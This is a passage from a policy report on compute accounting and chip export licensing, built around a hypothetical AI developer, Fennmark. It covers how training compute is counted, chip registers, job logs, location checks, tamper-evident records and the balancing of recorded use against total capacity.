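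"Training compute" also means different things at the two thresholds. At the lower one, it covers only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters, but at the higher one it generally covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the generation of some training data. Someone copying a developer's figure from one form to the other could make a mistake without noticing.

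### What counts towards a model

The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, is shorter than the Commission's guidelines and mostly covers what to leave out. Erben and colleagues instead define what to include. They would count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. All three sets of guidance are meant to measure how capable a model is likely to be.

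In the table, an asterisk marks a case that the guidance does not name, where the entry applies its general rule.

| Compute spent on | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation to save memory | Exclude | Exclude | Enters through the hardware estimate* |
| Discarded branches and failed runs | Exclude discarded branches | Exclude if nothing carries over into the model* | Exclude if they update nothing in the final model* |
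| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Include, with rejected samples, unless the data are public | Include if the data depend on the model's current state |
| Training a teacher model | No rule | Exclude | Include the teacher's work in producing detailed labels |
| Fine-tuning | Report only the best variant in a period | Include | Include |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | Exclude if they are discarded versions | Exclude | Exclude* |
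| Evaluations and red-teaming | No rule | Exclude | Exclude* |
| Answers bought from another company's model | No rule | Include if the resulting data are not public* | Exclude if other developers could reuse them* |

**Failed runs and discarded branches.** The Forum argues for leaving out a discarded branch because the final model contains no information from it. That makes sense for predicting what the final model can do. It works less well for a licence, because a discarded branch may be a complete model that somebody could still use or give to a restricted company. A developer might also merge the branch's weights into the final model later, and the European Commission counts the training of merged weights. Fennmark should therefore keep a record of each branch until it has deleted the weights. A run that crashes and restarts from its last saved copy is simpler, since only the work after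 that copy is lost.

**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Suppose an earlier 200-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens, and the best trillion are among Fennmark's 8 trillion training tokens. Generation needs only forward passes, so it takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate the rejected tokens, which brings Fennmark's total to 1.36 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

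The exception for public data creates a way around this. Read literally, it would let Fennmark publish the trillion tokens and subtract the compute used to make them, though it is unclear from the text whether Fennmark would also have to publish the rejected nine trillion. The Commission made the exception because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic data from other public data. That is a good reason to exempt data a developer downloads, but not data it made itself and has the job logs for.

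A FLOP count also understates how much of a data centre this work can occupy. If the chips reach only 10% utilisation while generating text, those 4 × 10^24 FLOP take about 11 million chip-hours, more than the training run used.

**Teacher models.** In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". If Fennmark trained a teacher with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a student with 2 × 10^24, the European Commission would not add the teacher's training to the student's total. The student may be much more capable than one would expect from its own total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation among several methods that can use significant compute and improve a model but often go uncounted. Adding the teacher's training in full to each student's total would be odd too, because the operations of a teacher with 20 students would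 count 20 times. Recording each student's teacher would at least let an assessor see the connection.

**Fine-tuning.** After the main training run, developers train a model further to follow instructions or reason better. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of this work for Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as the main run, while DeepSeek used about 20% of the total compute for its R1 model on later training. Fennmark's total would be 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP if it followed Llama's pattern, and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is past the threshold, if it followed DeepSeek's. The Commission treats all later development by the same company as part of the same model, so Fennmark can't start a new count for each update.

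A different rule applies to another company that modifies Fennmark's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of Fennmark's run is about 2.25 million chip-hours, or about 3,100 H100s running for a month. A restricted company could stay below that level and still have more than four times the capacity that the US access threshold allows.

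**Purchased queries.** A developer may also pay to use another company's model to write training examples or grade answers. Erben and colleagues describe how the research institute AllenAI did this for a 405-billion-parameter version of its Tülu model. Several models answered a set of prompts, a capable outside model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers, and AllenAI trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues leave most of the resulting data out of their count because they consider it reusable, but they include the final training step.

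A developer that buys tokens from an outside model can hardly count the work behind them accurately, because it usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has. The right figure for Fennmark's own chips is zero, because the work ran elsewhere. Fennmark's records should still list the seller, the model, the number of tokens and what Fennmark did with them, in case the authority wants to count them towards a limit on the model.

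These exclusions should affect only the total for a model. A licence that limits who uses chips needs a complete record of chip-hours, because a failed experiment for a restricted company uses the same hardware as a successful one. Fennmark can meet both requirements by logging every job once and marking whether it counts towards a particular model's total. An assessor can then see what Fennmark left out and reverse a decision without asking for new data.

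### Can safety work be exempt without inviting abuse?

A developer just below a compute threshold has a reason to skip safety tests if running them would put it over the threshold. Fennmark has only 4 × 10^23 FLOP to spare, and a thorough set of evaluations could use a good part of that. Exempting safety work removes this incentive. It also makes the compute count a more accurate estimate of capability, since testing a model doesn't usually make it more capable.

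The objection is that a developer can call almost anything safety work. Training a model on human preferences makes it less likely to give harmful answers and also makes it a better product. If the label alone determined what counted, Fennmark could lower its count by labeling its most useful fine-tuning as safety work.

The guidelines are less open to this abuse than a general exemption would be. They exclude "purely diagnostic processes" that do not improve the model's capabilities, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Training that updates the model's parameters still counts, even if its purpose is safety. It is much easier for an assessor to check whether a job changed the model than why someone ran it.

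Some cases remain hard to classify. Suppose Fennmark spends 300,000 chip-hours on red-teaming in March and leaves them out of its count. In May, its researchers use the transcripts to train the model. The March hours should then probably count after all, but Fennmark will notice only if its records link the transcripts to the job that produced them. Or suppose Fennmark evaluates ten versions of a model and releases the best one. The tests helped it get a better model, even though they changed no parameters.

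The exemption seems reasonable if it depends on where a job's outputs went and if Fennmark reports exempt hours separately, so that a sudden rise in them just below a threshold would be visible. A drawback of this narrow rule is that safety training still reduces Fennmark's remaining allowance. An authority that also wanted to protect safety training could grant a fixed extra allowance for it, which would limit how much a developer could gain by mislabelling.

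### How much error to allow

The European Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, if the developer documents its assumptions. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring some minor layers of the model.

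For Fennmark's run of 6.74 million chip-hours, those allowances are equivalent to the following number of H100s running for a 30-day month:

| Allowance | Chip-hours | H100s for a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.02 million | About 2,800 |
| 20% | 1.35 million | About 1,870 |
| 5% | 337,000 | About 470 |

Only the last of these is below the 757 chips that fit under the US access threshold. Erben and colleagues defend their figure by pointing out that compute thresholds separate models ten times apart in size, so a 20% error rarely matters. A licence that limits a customer to a few hundred chips needs much more precision. Chip-hours don't depend on utilisation or the model's design, so Fennmark can measure them far more accurately than FLOP.

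### Promising a share of compute

Some conditions might require a developer to spend a minimum share of its compute on a purpose such as safety research. A promise by OpenAI shows how many terms such a condition has to define. In July 2023, the company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, with a new Superalignment team leading the work. In May 2024, the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

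The wording of the promise would make it hard for an outsider to check, even with full access to the logs. Imagine a company that had secured 10,000 chips when it made the same promise, and then ran an average of 50,000 over the next four years. The promise could mean:

| Reading of "20%" | Chips in continuous use | Share of what the company actually ran |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's output from the original chips, spread over four years | 500 | 1% |
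| A fifth of the original chips for all four years | 2,000 | 4% |
| A fifth of everything the company runs | 10,000 | 20% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the third reading, though many people who heard "20% of its compute" probably understood it that way. "Secured" might also include chips the company had ordered but not yet received.

A four-year period lets a company provide no compute for three years and still say it intends to catch up. Unclear ownership is also a problem. After OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, it was uncertain whether alignment work elsewhere in the company should count, or who could complain if there was too little of it.

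If a licence required Fennmark to reserve compute for safety research, the condition could read:

> Each calendar quarter, Fennmark will make at least 5% of the TPP-weighted chip-hours on its registered chips available to jobs that the head of safety research has approved. Within 30 days of the end of the quarter, it will report the hours available and the hours used.

The condition counts both the hours available and the hours used. Fennmark therefore can't meet it by offering time when no researcher can use it, and doesn't break it if the researchers need less than expected. The condition would also have to name a successor in case Fennmark abolishes the post.

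## Recording the chips, the users and the jobs

An assessor checking a condition written in chip-hours has to cross-reference Fennmark's chip register, customer file and job log, so the three need shared identifiers. The assessor should be able to identify which customer was using a given chip at 3 p.m. on 12 February, and find every chip that a corporate group's subsidiaries used that month.

Both searches fail easily. For example, if the job log lists servers by nickname and the register by serial number, someone has to match the two by hand, and the assessor has to trust the matching.

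### The chip register

The register should have an entry for each chip, containing:

- its serial number, and the device identifier that it reports electronically
- its model, from which staff can look up its TPP
- its legal owner and, if different, the company that holds it
- its site, rack and server
- the date it arrived, with the purchase and delivery papers
- each move and repair, with dates
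- the date it left, where it went and who received it

A register of servers is easier to keep than a register of chips, but it doesn't show when a technician replaces a failed chip in an eight-chip server, because the server's serial number stays the same. Failed chips are also an obvious route for diversion, because nobody expects to see them again. If 5% of Fennmark's chips failed each year, 500 would leave the building, about two-thirds of the number that fits under the US access threshold. The register should link each failed chip to a receipt from the manufacturer or recycler that gives the chip's serial number.

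A chip's owner and holder can differ because data centres often house their customers' servers. A 2026 legal briefing on Mondaq advises operators to know which GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip Nvidia makes) they are hosting, who owns them, and who accesses them and why. It warns that operators outside the United States may also face liability over restricted chips or sanctioned users in their buildings, even when these arrive through a subtenant.

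When Fennmark rents chips in another company's data centre, it may never learn their serial numbers, but it can still record the provider, site, chip model, quantity and dates. These entries belong in a separate part of the register, so that an authority adding up several companies' registers does not count the same chips twice.

### Checking the register against papers and physical counts

Fennmark's register starts a quarter with 10,000 chips. Delivery papers record 64 new chips and 30 warranty replacements coming in, while 34 chips go out for repair and 6 go to a recycler. The register should end the quarter at 10,054. If a physical count comes to 10,046, eight chips are missing, the equivalent of one server, and Fennmark has to find them or document where they went.

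Paperwork from a single supplier may not be enough. *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (The News International, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US senators the company stopped supplying Megaspeed, a data-centre operator, in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted equipment inspections. However, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found large later imports. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chips can reach a buyer through server makers and distributors. An assessor who relied only on Nvidia's account would have expected no deliveries after June 2025, so the comparison should also include customs records.

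Shipping papers can also describe the goods too vaguely to be useful. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that a company disclosed 32 servers with Nvidia H200 chips at a Shanghai data centre in documents that gave no serial numbers. The same company had received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia labelled "storage chassis". The shipping papers don't establish whether that shipment contained the servers.

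A serial number helps, but it does not identify the buyer on its own. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg found the serial number of an Nvidia GB300 rack at the same Shanghai site. A public warranty database showed that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had made the rack, but Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. An authority could identify buyers by requiring sellers to report each serial number with the buyer's name. The monthly reports under the November rule do not pair the two.

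Replica servers like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme can pass as real in a physical count. The US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants staged thousands of them and sent at least $510 million worth of real servers to China in a few weeks of 2025. Fortune (2026) adds that cameras allegedly filmed two people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas, which later passed as real in a US Commerce Department audit as well.

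An assessor can make this much harder by choosing servers at random, having staff switch them on, and comparing the identifiers that the chips report with those in the register. Fennmark has 1,250 eight-chip servers. If 95 of them were replicas, hiding the loss of 760 chips, a random sample of 38 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 12 were replicas, the assessor would need to test about 275 servers for the same chance. Fennmark should not learn which servers are in the sample until the assessor is standing in front of them, because otherwise it could move working machines into place.

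### Checking where the chips are

A location check estimates where a chip is without anyone visiting it. The simplest method looks up the chip's internet address, which is weak evidence of its location. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that a proxy or other relay could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China. A relay could also make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia.

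A better method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a two-millisecond round trip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 300 kilometres. A slow connection can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key it holds, or another computer near the trusted server could answer for it.

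*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) presents location checks as a cheap way for chip owners to show that they still have their chips. It warns that such mechanisms would need strong protection against physical tampering, possibly by states.

Nvidia already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers. According to Nvidia's developer site, a program on each server sends data about the chips to an online service, which lists them by data centre. The service also checks, daily or on demand, that each chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered, using measurements that the chip signs. These signed checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fennmark could list its H100s, which belong to the earlier Hopper generation, but could not use the service to prove that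 they were genuine.

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool that the customer managed. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the optional version unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that it would keep checking equipment in person at customers' sites after delivery.

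It is unclear how much Nvidia itself will learn from this. Before the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that the company did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or penalise customers that ignore it. An assessor should ask which chips on the register are missing from the tool, because a missing chip may be switched off, not yet enrolled, or gone.

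The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

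That would not necessarily mean continuous tracking. "Periodic on-site audits or inventories" would qualify as a mechanism under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, which would give an operator time to move equipment. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the committee's version passed 42 to 0 and did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off.

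Sources disagree on whether chip makers could meet a stricter requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, and not in writing, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Fleet Intelligence makes the strongest form of the industry's objection harder to believe, although estimating the location of a cooperative customer's chip is much easier than locating one that a smuggler is trying to hide.

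### One job from request to record

In February, Heron Research asks Fennmark for chips to fine-tune a model that helps shoppers find products. Heron rents 400 chips at this point, and this job needs 256 of them. A complete record might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Heron Research, customer 0417 | Customer file |
| Ultimate parent | Group with headquarters in a restricted country; checked 4 January | Ownership documents |
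| Project and limit | HR-03; no more than 400 H100s at once | Contract and scheduler settings |
| Approved purpose | Fine-tune a product-search model; approved 9 February | Customer's request and approval form |
| Chips allocated | 256 H100s, listed by serial number | Scheduler and chip register |
| First attempt | 10 February, 09:00 to 11 February, 05:00 UTC | Scheduler |
| Second attempt | 11 February, 06:00 to 12 February, 22:00 UTC | Scheduler |
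| Chip-hours | 5,120 + 10,240 = 15,360 | Calculation |
| Model produced | Heron-Search 2, with a fingerprint of its weights | Model register |
| Delivery | Copied to Heron's storage on 13 February | Transfer log |

Most of these records should exist before the job starts. Fennmark's staff check Heron's owners when it becomes a customer and again on a fixed schedule. Someone outside the sales team approves the purpose. The scheduler, which decides when and where each job runs, rejects any job that lacks an active project code or exceeds the project's limit. A purpose that staff fill in at the end of the month is much weaker evidence, because by then they know which answer would be convenient.

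The job has two attempts because a chip failed after 20 hours and the scheduler restarted the work with a replacement server. The record needs the chips' serial numbers for each attempt, since the replacement server had different chips. It also needs the hours for both attempts, since reporting only the successful one would leave out 5,120 chip-hours, a third of the total.

The last two rows connect the chips to what they produced. The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the weights. If Heron later supplied the model to another company, an investigator with a copy could use the fingerprint to match it to this job. Even a small change to the weights would produce a different code, so the fingerprint is less useful if someone has deliberately disguised the copy.

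### What each tool records and misses

No standard data-centre tool produces the whole record, so Fennmark has to assemble it from several systems built for other purposes, such as sharing machines fairly or billing.

| Source | Records | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster scheduler, such as Slurm | User, account, chips allocated, start and stop | Customer's owners; true purpose; work started outside the scheduler |
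| Supercomputing allocation system | Approved project, lead researcher, hours granted and charged | Whether the program matches the proposal |
| Chip telemetry | Device identifier, activity, power, temperature | Customer and purpose |
| Fleet monitoring | Chips by site, their health and configuration | Chips without the software; customer and purpose |
| Cloud bill | Paying account, chip type, time charged, labels | Activity within reserved capacity; customers of a reseller |
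| Token records | Account key, model, time, tokens in and out | Chips used; people sharing a key |

Slurm, an open-source scheduler that many supercomputers use, comes closest to a job log, but an assessor should check its settings first. Its accounting database does not track GPUs unless an administrator turns this on. Slurm also accepts jobs without a valid account unless the administrator requires one. When a job restarts under the same number, the standard job report shows only the latest attempt, so it would show 10,240 chip-hours for Heron's job unless the person running the report asked for earlier attempts.

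Slurm can also overcount. If the central controller loses track of a job, the database may keep the job open with no end time, and its hours continue to accumulate. Administrators call these runaway jobs and can list and close them. A 256-chip job that stayed open for a week after it stopped would add 43,008 chip-hours that nobody used.

Supercomputing centres have more experience than AI companies in tying computing hours to approved purposes. Under the US Department of Energy's INCITE programme, for instance, researchers propose projects, reviewers assess them, and the successful ones receive an allotment of computing time. Fennmark could do the same for its own researchers and its customers. But nobody could tell from the accounts whether a project approved for climate modelling was actually doing it.

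Telemetry, the stream of measurements from the chips themselves, can show that something ran even if the scheduler has no record of a job. Jacobs distinguishes Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager, which measures individual servers, from its Base Command software, which schedules jobs. Neither can replace the other in an audit, because Data Center GPU Manager can show that a chip was busy but not for which customer, while Base Command identifies the customer only for jobs scheduled through it.

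The standard "GPU utilisation" reading gives the share of time during which at least one program was running on the chip. It is easy to confuse with the share of peak arithmetic, which an earlier section used to calculate FLOP. A chip could read 100% while working at 40% of its peak rate, and an assessor who put 100% into the hardware formula would then get two and a half times the right answer.

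Single readings can also mislead. The Vanguard USA reports that nearly 60% of the more than 12,000 GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample showed no activity when observed, but Lava noted that this was only a snapshot. Fennmark should keep readings taken at least once a minute throughout the period.

Cloud bills are the best starting point for chips that an applicant rents, because they come from another company that has a reason to charge for every hour. They are good evidence of access but poor evidence of use, since a company that reserves 500 chips for a month pays for all 500 whether it uses them or not. Labels on a bill usually apply only from the day someone adds them. If Fennmark labels a group of rented servers "Heron" on 20 May, the charges for the first 19 days of the month may remain unlabelled.

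Token records cover customers who send questions to a finished model and never handle a chip. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that customer checks work differently for inference. A training customer is typically a large, identifiable company that commits to a long job, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs. A customer could also spread its requests over many accounts. Monitoring individual requests raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not. Fennmark rarely needs the text of requests for compute accounting, because the account, model, time and token counts are usually enough.

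No one seems to have published measurements of how often AI companies' job records name the wrong customer or purpose. An assessor can estimate this for one applicant by tracing a random sample of jobs back to contracts and approvals. Finding no errors in 300 jobs would give about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all job records are wrong. However, the errors could be in the records of the largest jobs, so the assessor should make a job's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours.

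### Separate clusters or separate accounts

Fennmark can separate Heron's work from everyone else's physically, by giving it its own cluster, or logically, by using accounts, labels and access rules on shared machines. A middle option is to reserve particular servers for it in a shared cluster.

| Method | Main cost | What an assessor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cluster | Idle chips; separate network and storage | Maximum possible use, by counting chips and checking connections |
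| Dedicated servers in a shared cluster | Idle chips | Maximum use, if the access rules stayed in force |
| Shared servers with accounts and limits | Little extra hardware; more record-keeping | Recorded use, if the logs and settings are accurate |

Suppose Heron needs 300 chips on average but 600 at busy times. A separate cluster of 600 would leave an average of 300 idle, or 216,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. At $2.50 per chip-hour, Fennmark would lose $540,000 in possible sales each month unless Heron paid for the full reservation. On a shared cluster, other customers could use most of that time.

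Fennmark is paying for a limit that does not depend on its logs. Even if every job record is false, Heron cannot have used more than 432,000 chip-hours a month on 600 chips, or had access to more than about 9.5 million TPP there. The assessor still has to confirm that no cable or software connection lets Heron's jobs reach other chips. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypting the connections between chips to verify which ones can work together, and perhaps to limit how many can, but they think this needs more research.

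Accounts and limits are much easier to change. An administrator could raise Heron's limit from 600 chips to 2,000 on a Friday evening and restore it on Monday, and an assessor who saw only Monday's settings would find nothing wrong. Fennmark would need to log every settings change in a record that the administrator could not edit. The administrator could also run Heron's work under an internal researcher's account without changing Heron's limit.

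Dedicated servers seem the best value for a customer like Heron, whose limit is a few hundred chips. Fennmark would name 75 eight-chip servers, let only Heron's jobs run on them, and prevent those jobs from running anywhere else. Telemetry from the other servers would then be a fairly direct check on leaks. A separate cluster makes more sense if the authority does not trust Fennmark's administrators, because the other two methods depend on them. For a permitted customer with twenty chips, accounts are enough.

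### Jobs that don't fit one customer or one model

Shared inference servers are the hardest to divide, because one chip may process requests from dozens of customers at the same time. Fennmark can record the chip-hours of the whole group of servers and then split them by tokens, but the result depends on which tokens it counts. In one day, Heron sends long documents and receives short summaries, while the other customers mostly ask for long answers:

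| | Heron | All others | Heron's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in | 900 million | 100 million | 90% |
| Tokens out | 10 million | 90 million | 10% |
| All tokens, counted equally | 910 million | 190 million | 83% |
| Tokens out weighted five times | 950 million | 550 million | 63% |

The last method is the most defensible if tests on the same servers show that producing a token occupies the chips about five times as long as reading one. Fennmark should document the test and repeat it when it changes the model or the hardware. It should not switch methods during a reporting period. None of these shares measures Heron's access, since Heron might have been able to send ten times as many requests. A limit on Heron's tokens per minute would let Fennmark estimate the largest number of chips Heron could occupy, though the US rule does not say how to convert a token limit into a number of chips.

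Synthetic data causes the opposite problem, in which one job contributes to several models. An earlier section described a job of 4 × 10^24 FLOP that generated text for training. If Fennmark uses the text for three models, each model's total may need to include the full amount, but the chips did the work only once. Adding the three totals would count 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for this job, three times the true figure. Fennmark can avoid this by giving the dataset its own identifier, recording the job once, and linking all three models to it. Staff can then include the job in any model's total without counting it three times in the data centre's total.

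In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A run alternates thousands of times between producing answers, which is inference, and adjusting parameters, which is training. In a ten-day run, 700 chips might generate answers while 300 update the model. The whole run would use 240,000 chip-hours, but if Fennmark logged the answering as ordinary inference, only 72,000 would appear as training.

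Every part of such a run, including requests to inference servers that also handle customers' traffic, should carry the same run identifier. Some developers use the same chips for training and inference and switch between them every few minutes. The scheduler then records a single job, and only the training program's own log shows the split. Fennmark doesn't need the split to enforce a limit on who uses the chips, only to enforce a condition that treats training and inference differently.

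Reselling capacity hides the end user. If a reseller rents 300 of Fennmark's chips and passes 200 to Heron, Fennmark's log will attribute all 300 to the reseller. A contract can require the reseller to open a separate sub-account for each customer and supply that customer's ownership documents. Fennmark could then apply its own limits to each sub-account. If the reseller won't name its customers, the cautious approach is to count all 300 chips as available to restricted companies until it does. This overstates the total if the customers aren't restricted, but it gives the reseller a reason to cooperate.

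### Protecting the log

Good records lose much of their value if staff can rewrite them before an audit. One defence is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a fingerprint of the kind Fennmark uses to identify model weights. If someone changes Heron's 256 chips to 56 in an old entry, that entry's hash will no longer match the copy in the next one.

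Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and hide the change by recalculating every later hash. Fennmark should therefore send the latest hash every day to an outside party, such as the assessor or a time-stamping service. The outside party learns nothing about the jobs from the hash, but can later use it to check whether the log up to that day has changed. A related structure called a Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains. If the log had a million entries, Fennmark could prove to the assessor that a particular entry is in it by supplying about 20 hashes, without showing other customers' jobs.

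These methods detect later changes to entries, but not entries that were false when written or jobs that nobody logged. Numbering the entries in sequence helps reveal deletions, and O'Gara and colleagues include monotonic counters, which can only go up, among the hardware components that could support trustworthy reporting. Copying telemetry to a separate system also helps, since a dishonest administrator would have to leave the same job out of both systems.

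Gaps in telemetry need an explanation too. In October 2026, Lava disclosed a flaw in a widely used program for exporting Nvidia's GPU measurements. The flaw let an outsider crash the monitoring without a password, and The Vanguard USA reports that Nvidia has fixed it. A two-hour gap at Fennmark could come from an attack, a faulty update or a deliberate shutdown. Recording when monitoring stopped, who restarted it and what the other systems showed would help an assessor tell these causes apart.

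All systems should record time in UTC and synchronise their clocks, because otherwise two jobs that ran one after the other can appear to overlap. If a 400-chip job ends at 12:00 and another 400-chip job starts at the same moment on a server whose clock is two minutes slow, the log shows 800 chips in use from 11:58 to 12:00. That would appear to break a 757-chip limit. Local time creates a larger error when clocks go back in autumn, because one hour appears twice. For 10,000 chips, that hour amounts to 10,000 chip-hours.

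Fennmark should also divide responsibilities so that no one person could hide a customer. Sales staff can propose customers, but the compliance team approves them. Administrators run the scheduler, but another team controls the stored copies of its logs. Neither team should be able to approve its own corrections. A company with only a few administrators could pay an outside firm to hold the copies.

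US export rules generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years, which is also a sensible minimum for the job log and chip register. Detailed telemetry takes more space, but the amount is manageable. At 100 bytes per chip per minute, 10,000 chips produce about 1.4 gigabytes a day, or 2.6 terabytes in five years. The applicant should also keep old software manuals and field definitions, because without them a column name such as "acct2" may be impossible to interpret four years later.

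Some corrections are legitimate, and a system that never records any is suspicious. Staff should keep the original entry and add a second one that reverses it, with the reason, the evidence, the date and the names of the people who requested and approved the correction. If Fennmark moves 12,000 chip-hours from Heron to an internal project two days before a report is due, the assessor can see the change and ask for the original request. If staff overwrote the entry instead, the assessor would see only what looked like an ordinary internal job.

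### How common errors appear in the records

Untagged jobs usually show up as a large "other" or "unassigned" category. Suppose Fennmark's June report has 90,000 unassigned chip-hours, equal to 125 chips running all month. Many of these may be tests by engineers who forgot to enter a project code. Making the code compulsory will remove the category, but staff in a hurry may start using one valid code for everything. An assessor should look for a project whose hours jump just after the rule takes effect, especially if its jobs come from many unrelated users.

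Comparing the chip register with power records can reveal retired chips that still draw power. Fennmark's register lists eight servers as retired on 10 April, but in May their rack still draws about as much power as eight busy servers would. Staff may have updated the register before unplugging the machines, or put other servers in the rack. Someone may also be running jobs on chips that no longer count towards Fennmark's capacity. The device identifiers in the rack would show which chips are there, and the scheduler should show whether they have any authorised work.

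Customers with the same parent are harder to notice because each customer's file can be correct by itself. Heron rents 400 chips and lists its parent as a group in Shenzhen. Kestrel Data, in another country, also rents 400 and lists a holding company in Luxembourg. The Shenzhen group owns the holding company, so the two customers together have 800 chips. A report that sorts customers by the name in the "parent" field will list them separately, with 400 chips each.

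Differences in spelling or in the translation of Chinese names can have the same effect. Fennmark should record the whole ownership chain and give each company in it a stable identifier. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks already use, would work for companies that have one. Staff can also search for accounts that share a billing address, a payment method or an administrator's login key. A shared login key is a good reason to ask for the ownership documents again, though it does not prove common ownership, since both companies might use the same contractor.

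## Balancing recorded use against total capacity

A job that nobody logged leaves no entry for an assessor to test, however well Fennmark protects its logs. To look for one, the assessor starts from everything the chips could have done in a period and subtracts everything the records can explain:

> Unaccounted compute = available capacity − (supported use + idle time + maintenance + overhead)

Recorded use counts as "supported" only if evidence beyond the log entry backs it, such as an approval, an invoice or an entry in the model register. Every term in the balance is in chip-hours.

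The table shows figures for an ordinary 30-day month at Fennmark. Each error is one standard deviation, so the true figure should be within that distance of the recorded figure about two-thirds of the time.

| Term | Chip-hours | Share of capacity | Error (±) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available capacity | 7,200,000 | 100% | 7,200 | Chip register, physical count |
| Supported use | 5,760,000 | 80% | 57,600 | Job log, approvals, invoices |
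| Idle time | 650,000 | 9% | 32,500 | Chip telemetry |
| Maintenance | 180,000 | 2.5% | 9,000 | Repair tickets, receipts |
| Overhead | 250,000 | 3.5% | 50,000 | System logs, timed samples |
| Unaccounted compute | 360,000 | 5% | 83,700 | Calculation |

The gap of 5% is equivalent to 500 chips running all month.

### What goes into each term

Available capacity is the most certain figure. Fennmark counts each chip from the hour it enters service, so 64 chips that start work at the beginning of the 21st day add 15,360 chip-hours to the month, rather than the 46,080 they would add over the full month. Chips awaiting repair stay in the total because Fennmark subtracts their hours later as maintenance. The most serious error is a chip missing from the register. If 100 chips are missing, Fennmark understates its capacity by 72,000 chip-hours, and the balance omits any work those chips did.

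Errors in supported use come from wrong start and end times and from counting the same hours twice. Suppose Heron reserves 400 chips for the month, or 288,000 chip-hours, but its jobs use only 180,000. Fennmark can enter the other 108,000 under Heron's use or under idle time. If it enters them under both, its total will be 108,000 chip-hours too high, which could hide another job that used the equivalent of 150 chips for the month.

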